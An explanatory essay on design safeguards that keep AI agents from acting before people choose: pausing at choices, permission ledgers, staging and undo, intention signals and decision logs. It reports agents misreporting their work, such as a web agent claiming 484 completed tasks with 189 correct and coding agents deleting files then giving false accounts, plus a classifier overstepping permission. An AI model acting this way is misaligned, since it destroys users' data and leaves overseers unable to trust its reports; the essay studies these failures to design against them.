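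In January 2026 a UNECE working group endorsed new rules for assisted driving. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), they allow a car to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improvements in driver monitoring but warned that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

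UNECE's members adopted the new rules in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Such amendments take effect only after about six months, during which a blocking minority of countries can object (European Commission, 2025). *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists 2 October 2026 as the expected date for amendments adopted that March, so the June rules should take effect around January 2027. EU governments may also vote on approving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", now called "Tesla Assisted Driving", possibly on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

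Under the new rules, a driver can be responsible for an overtaking manoeuvre that she neither started nor approved. Olson describes a *responsibility-authority double bind*, in which an operator must answer for a system but lacks the authority to take every necessary control action. The driver does have the authority, since she can take over, but she may not have time to use it, especially if the car pulls out just as she is checking her mirror. Keeping her hands on the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, but she still has to see why the car shouldn't be overtaking.

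## Design safeguards against unwanted early action

A person who has to catch a machine's mistakes will sometimes be too late, however careful she is. Designers can change the machine or the task so that she has fewer to catch. The table lists six ways to do this and shows which ones researchers have tried with people.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
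| Pausing where there is a choice | Authorship and consent | User study with 10 people | Slower work, needless pauses |
| Asking or acting as the user has instructed | Consent | Survey of 30 people who judged written scenarios | Interruptions |
| Starting only on a sign of intention | Authorship | Small laboratory studies of tapping and pointing | No help for someone who has noticed nothing |
| Staging, backups and undo | Authorship, and the chance to repair harm | Software tests | Storage and time spent reviewing |
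| Permission records | Consent | Proposal only | More questions, and records to keep up to date |
| Decision logs | Responsibility | Proposal only | Loss of privacy |

### Pausing where there is a choice

A blind shopper asked a web agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours shared the lowest price. The agent followed her instruction by picking one, but it didn't mention the others, so it made the choice before she knew there was one.

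Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, found that this happens often. Four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for everyday tasks for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. It had failed at 113, and in the other 182 the request left a choice open, such as a travel date or which of several equally cheap items to buy. In interviews about a sample of the tasks, participants said that in 95% of such cases they had not realised there were several valid options.

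Morae is the agent that Peng and colleagues built to stop at these points. At each step it does the following:

1. It carries out any action needed to see the choice properly, such as sorting the waters by price.
2. It generates questions about the task, such as whether several items fit the request or whether the request leaves out a detail the website needs. It answers them from the user's words, the page and what it has done so far.
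3. If any answer is yes, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to choose well. If so, it pauses and shows her the options, and if not, it collects more first. If no answer is yes, it carries on.

An agent that looked for choices before sorting would ask the shopper about waters that were not the cheapest. Simpler versions without this planning often paused too early.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which contained a choice. On the tasks with a choice, Morae paused at the right step 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent, and 18% for an agent that was only instructed to pause when preferences were unclear. But Morae completed only 44.8% of the tasks without a choice, while Operator completed 55.5%. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were mistaken, which implies that it interrupted more than a third of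 the tasks without a choice.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks in an online shop, a calendar and a word processor. They used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae is based on.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
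| Completion time in seconds | 129 | 87 | 56 |

All ten users preferred Morae, and they rated their control over choices at 6.7 out of 7. The pauses may not be the only reason. Morae also gave sound cues and built menus that a screen reader could read, while Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser, which made its results hard for these users to check. Newer agents would probably complete more of the tasks, but an agent that can reliably buy water may still not ask the user which flavour to buy.

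A pause before the machine acts can also rush someone who hasn't decided. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) propose letting people defer a suggestion as well as reject or modify it. Deferral is the option an undecided person most needs, though they have not tested the idea.

### A record of what the machine may do

Even when an assistant detects a choice correctly, it still needs to know whether it may make that choice itself. Tang and colleagues, whose assistant chooses among silence, asking, assisting and acting, settle this with their record of what the user has authorised. They call it a *permission ledger*, keep it separate from the assistant's estimate of what she wants, and write the rule for updating it as

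κ′ = K(κ, a, f),

where κ is the current ledger, κ′ the next one, a the assistant's latest action and f a verified permission event. Only three kinds of event count as f: she consents to something, changes the scope of a permission, or revokes one.

Suppose the calendar's owner has authorised her assistant to accept meetings about one project until the end of June.

| What happens | Estimated chance that she would accept | What the ledger permits |
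|---|---|---|
| A colleague invites her to a project meeting in May | 90% | The assistant may accept |
| The same colleague invites her to dinner | 97% | The assistant may ask or stay silent |
| She replies, "Yes, and accept any dinner with him this month" | 99% | After verifying this, the assistant may accept his dinners until the month ends |
| A week later she says, "Ask me about his dinners from now on" | 90% | The assistant may ask or stay silent |

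The assistant is surer about the first dinner than about the project meeting, yet it may accept only the meeting.

The separate limit on the risk of severe harm still applies to acts that the ledger permits. If that limit is 1% and a project meeting has a 3% chance of making the owner miss a hospital appointment, the assistant may not accept the meeting, however useful it looks. Tang and colleagues also suggest separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments. A developer could then let her coding agent edit files freely without letting it destroy the only copy of anything.

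Verification is the weak point, because something has to turn a person's words into a ledger entry. Claude Code's classifier failed at this step when it treated "clean up the PR" as permission. A form with boxes for scope and expiry date would be clearer, but people would tire of filling it in. Tang and colleagues offer a formal model and a survey of other people's work, so nobody yet knows how well users would maintain such a ledger.

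Ferreira makes a related proposal for assistants that accompany a person all day. The assistant acts under a *mandate*, a standing authorisation that its user can revoke. In one example, it notices a critical warning from the user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because she has not moved for hours. Her mandate may cover all three without determining which to raise first or whether to interrupt her at all. Ferreira calls this the *activation problem*. A ledger can't solve it either, because it lists only what the assistant may do.

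Ferreira also distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate from shutting the agent down. A customer may have the power to revoke the mandate while the software's vendor has the power to shut the agent down, so a customer who withdraws consent may still depend on the vendor to stop the program. This proposal is purely theoretical too.

### Asking first or acting first

The survey in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* tested how an assistant's mistakes in asking for confirmation affect trust. Thirty students and professionals, nearly all of whom had used AI agents, read logs of an assistant's work over a simulated week and imagined being its user. In the calendar example, a language student tells the assistant to always get confirmation before adding a review session. On Day 2 it proposes a 15-minute session and adds it after the student agrees. On Day 4 it correctly enters another session in a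 free slot, but it doesn't ask first and only reports the addition afterward.

Other logs concerned groceries, deliveries and preparing a workshop. In some of them, the user wanted the assistant to go ahead without asking. Participants rated their trust on Days 2, 4 and 7. They also rated whether the assistant had been right to ask or to go ahead. Both ratings used a scale from 1 to 5.

Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an assistant stopped following the user's instruction about asking, and rose by only 1.27 when it followed the instruction again. In the logs where the assistant followed the instruction, broke it and then followed it again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final act 4.71 for appropriateness. One participant commented that it takes a long run of good behaviour to make up for a single mistake.

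Needless questions also annoyed people, but acting without permission was the worse mistake. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that twice asked for approval after being told not to. In another part of the survey, participants chose between an assistant that handled approval as the user wished but left out some details, and one that got every detail right but handled approval wrongly. When the user wanted to approve first, 68.3% chose the assistant that asked, despite the missing details, but only 15.0% chose the one that went ahead when the user had delegated the task. Most people would therefore put up with an unnecessary question to get complete work.

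Participants seem to have judged by the user's stated wish rather than their own taste. When the two assistants' work was equally good, they chose the one that respected the request in 90.6% of cases where they personally preferred the opposite, and in 85.7% of cases where they agreed with the request. The survey therefore doesn't show whether calendar entries need approval in general, or how people react when the user has given no instruction. Its averages also combine the calendar with the other tasks. The assistant on Day 4 both disobeyed an order and acted before its user chose, and the disobedience may explain much of the lost trust.

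Current agents are not good at following users' wishes about when to act. When nine AI models were tested over simulated weeks, agents matched the user's preferred degree of initiative only 39% to 52% of the time. When the user wanted the agent to act, it made no valid attempt in 77% of cases. AI judges that rated trust from the same logs did not lower their ratings much for these mismatches, so a company that tested its assistant only on simulated users could miss what real users mind most.

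### Staging, backups and undo

An early act does less harm if the person can undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the reports that described actual or demonstrated harm and made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss, 31% involved easy recovery, and 29% involved recovery that took considerable effort. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a file they quickly restored, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users lose data.

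*Staging* holds a machine's changes in a separate place until a person commits them. The machine does not pre-empt her, because her options stay as they were. A backup only helps her repair the result after the machine has acted. An email draft works like staging because it stays unsent until she sends it. A reply that waits ten minutes in the outbox and then sends automatically gives her only a veto window, a limited time in which she can stop it.

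Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of a coding agent's changes for the user to accept or reject. It also takes snapshots, so the agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, they left the changes alone because they seemed to fit the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less from the user.

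With staging, the developer's lunch hour might go like this:

1. The agent works out that the folder of test results is breaking the build and deletes it. The deletion affects only the staged version of the disk, where the build now passes.
2. The developer returns to a list of three edited files and one deleted folder. The deletion is at the top, with a note that the agent did not create the folder and found no other copy.
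3. She asks her colleague about the folder, rejects the deletion and keeps the edits. His results never left the real disk.

If she had committed the whole list without reading it, she would need a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

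Suppose the developer has a complete snapshot from noon, but her colleague has since saved new results in a folder with the same name. Restoring the whole folder would bring back the old results and erase the new ones. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a snapshot erased whatever people had added later. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the program left the conflict unresolved. The developer should therefore copy the old files into a separate folder and let her colleague sort out any duplicates.

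Many tools that look like backups would not have saved his folder. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the program's rewind function doesn't cover files changed only by shell commands, which agents often use to delete things. A saved list of code changes contains only files under version control, as *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out, and people often keep bulky test results out of version control.

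*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that blocks plainly destructive commands and takes a snapshot before running uncertain ones. The system restores the snapshot if the command fails and discards it if the command succeeds. This protects the developer from a crashed installation but not from an unwanted deletion that succeeds.

Snapshots take time and space, so designers must also decide when to take them. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) made coding agents fail on 12 tasks and measured how quickly they recovered. The first snapshot saved 100 seconds, while a second, taken one step later, saved nothing. Time saved is a sensible measure for work the agent can redo, but not for a month of somebody else's test results, which justify a snapshot before any deletion.

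Rules that consider whether an action can be undone do not necessarily lead to fewer requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs using rules that sort actions by reversibility and also watch for data leaving the system. These rules would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. The sorting also depends on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the ratings matched those already in their list.

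### Acts that no undo reaches

Deleting a message after someone has read it doesn't erase what they learned from it. If the assistant accepts a friend's dinner invitation at noon, and the friend reads the reply and turns down another guest, the owner can still cancel at one o'clock, but cancelling doesn't undo what the friend told the other guest.

Some of these acts allow a partial remedy. The owner of a leaked password cannot make it secret again but can change it. Computer scientists call this a *compensating action*, and *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare such actions in advance and run them in reverse order if a task fails. Compensation never fully undoes the original act, though. A thief may already have used the password, and a consultant who receives a cancellation fee has still lost the hour.

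*Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save enough information to reverse destructive acts on its own machines, and that a person approve irreversible acts that affect anything outside them, such as sending emails. Under this rule, the calendar assistant could fill in drafts and block out time by itself but would have to ask before replying to anyone.

### Starting only on a sign of intention

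A machine can also wait until the person has begun to act. In many cars, brake assist adds pressure once the driver hits the pedal hard, and many electric bicycles add power only while the rider pedals. Myo-Action likewise moves a finger only after detecting activity in the person's muscle. This safeguard matters most for devices that move the body in ways a person can hardly resist, which are at the strong end of the range described in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026).

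The rule protects authorship because the person starts the act for her own reasons, but the act may still not feel like hers. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013) describes an experiment in which a computer helped people point at targets by pulling the cursor towards the targets. People kept their sense of agency with moderate help but lost some of it when the help became very strong, even though the computer had correctly identified what they wanted. A designer therefore has to limit how much the machine does after it starts.

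It is hard for software to find a sign that people give only after deciding. A calendar assistant could wait until its owner types "I'd love to come", then fill in the details and leave her to press send. It shouldn't treat opening the invitation as a sign, because people open invitations to decide whether to accept. The sign must also concern the act the software is about to take. A developer who asks for a repaired build hasn't indicated what they want done with a folder.

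Experiments support the rule only for taps and pointing, and its use in assistants has only been proposed. The rule also can't help a person who has noticed nothing. For example, brake assist doesn't help a driver who is looking in her mirror when a pedestrian steps out, so cars also have automatic emergency braking.

### Who decided what, and when

If the folder does disappear, the developer and her colleague will want to know how it happened, but the agent's own account is poor evidence. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

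The software around the agent should therefore write the log as each act happens. Tang and colleagues want the log to contain the evidence that triggered the act, the main uncertainties and the permission check, not an explanation composed afterwards. Undoing an act depends on the same records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that run continuously, found that rollback was their rarest capability. It also notes that a system can't reverse a decision's effects unless it recorded the link between the two when it acted.

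A log of the developer's lunch hour with staging might look like this:

| Time | Event | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| 11:52 | Request to repair the build | The developer |
| 12:31 | Deletion of the results folder proposed, with no permission on record | The agent |
| 12:31 | Deletion staged, folder kept on disk | A rule set by the developer's company |
| 13:20 | List of changes opened | The developer |
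| 13:24 | Deletion rejected, three edits accepted | The developer |

The entry at 13:20, which records when the owner opened the calendar assistant's note, is easy to leave out. But when the assistant uses a veto window, this entry would show whether she could have let the time pass on purpose. It wouldn't show whether she had decided or was still thinking. To find that out, the assistant needs an explicit answer.

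Ferreira would also have the assistant record when it deliberately holds back. An owner who misses the last place at a hearing could then find out whether her assistant overlooked the deadline or noticed it and decided not to disturb her.

Logs can also harm the people they record. An employer could use a record of when an employee opened each message to spy on her. An entry that reads "approved by the developer, 12:04" can make a developer look fully responsible for a command, even if it was the fiftieth she had been asked to approve that morning. A fairer log would include what the screen showed her and how many requests came before. Researchers could test whether managers or juries would then blame her less, using the kind of vignettes they already use to study blame.
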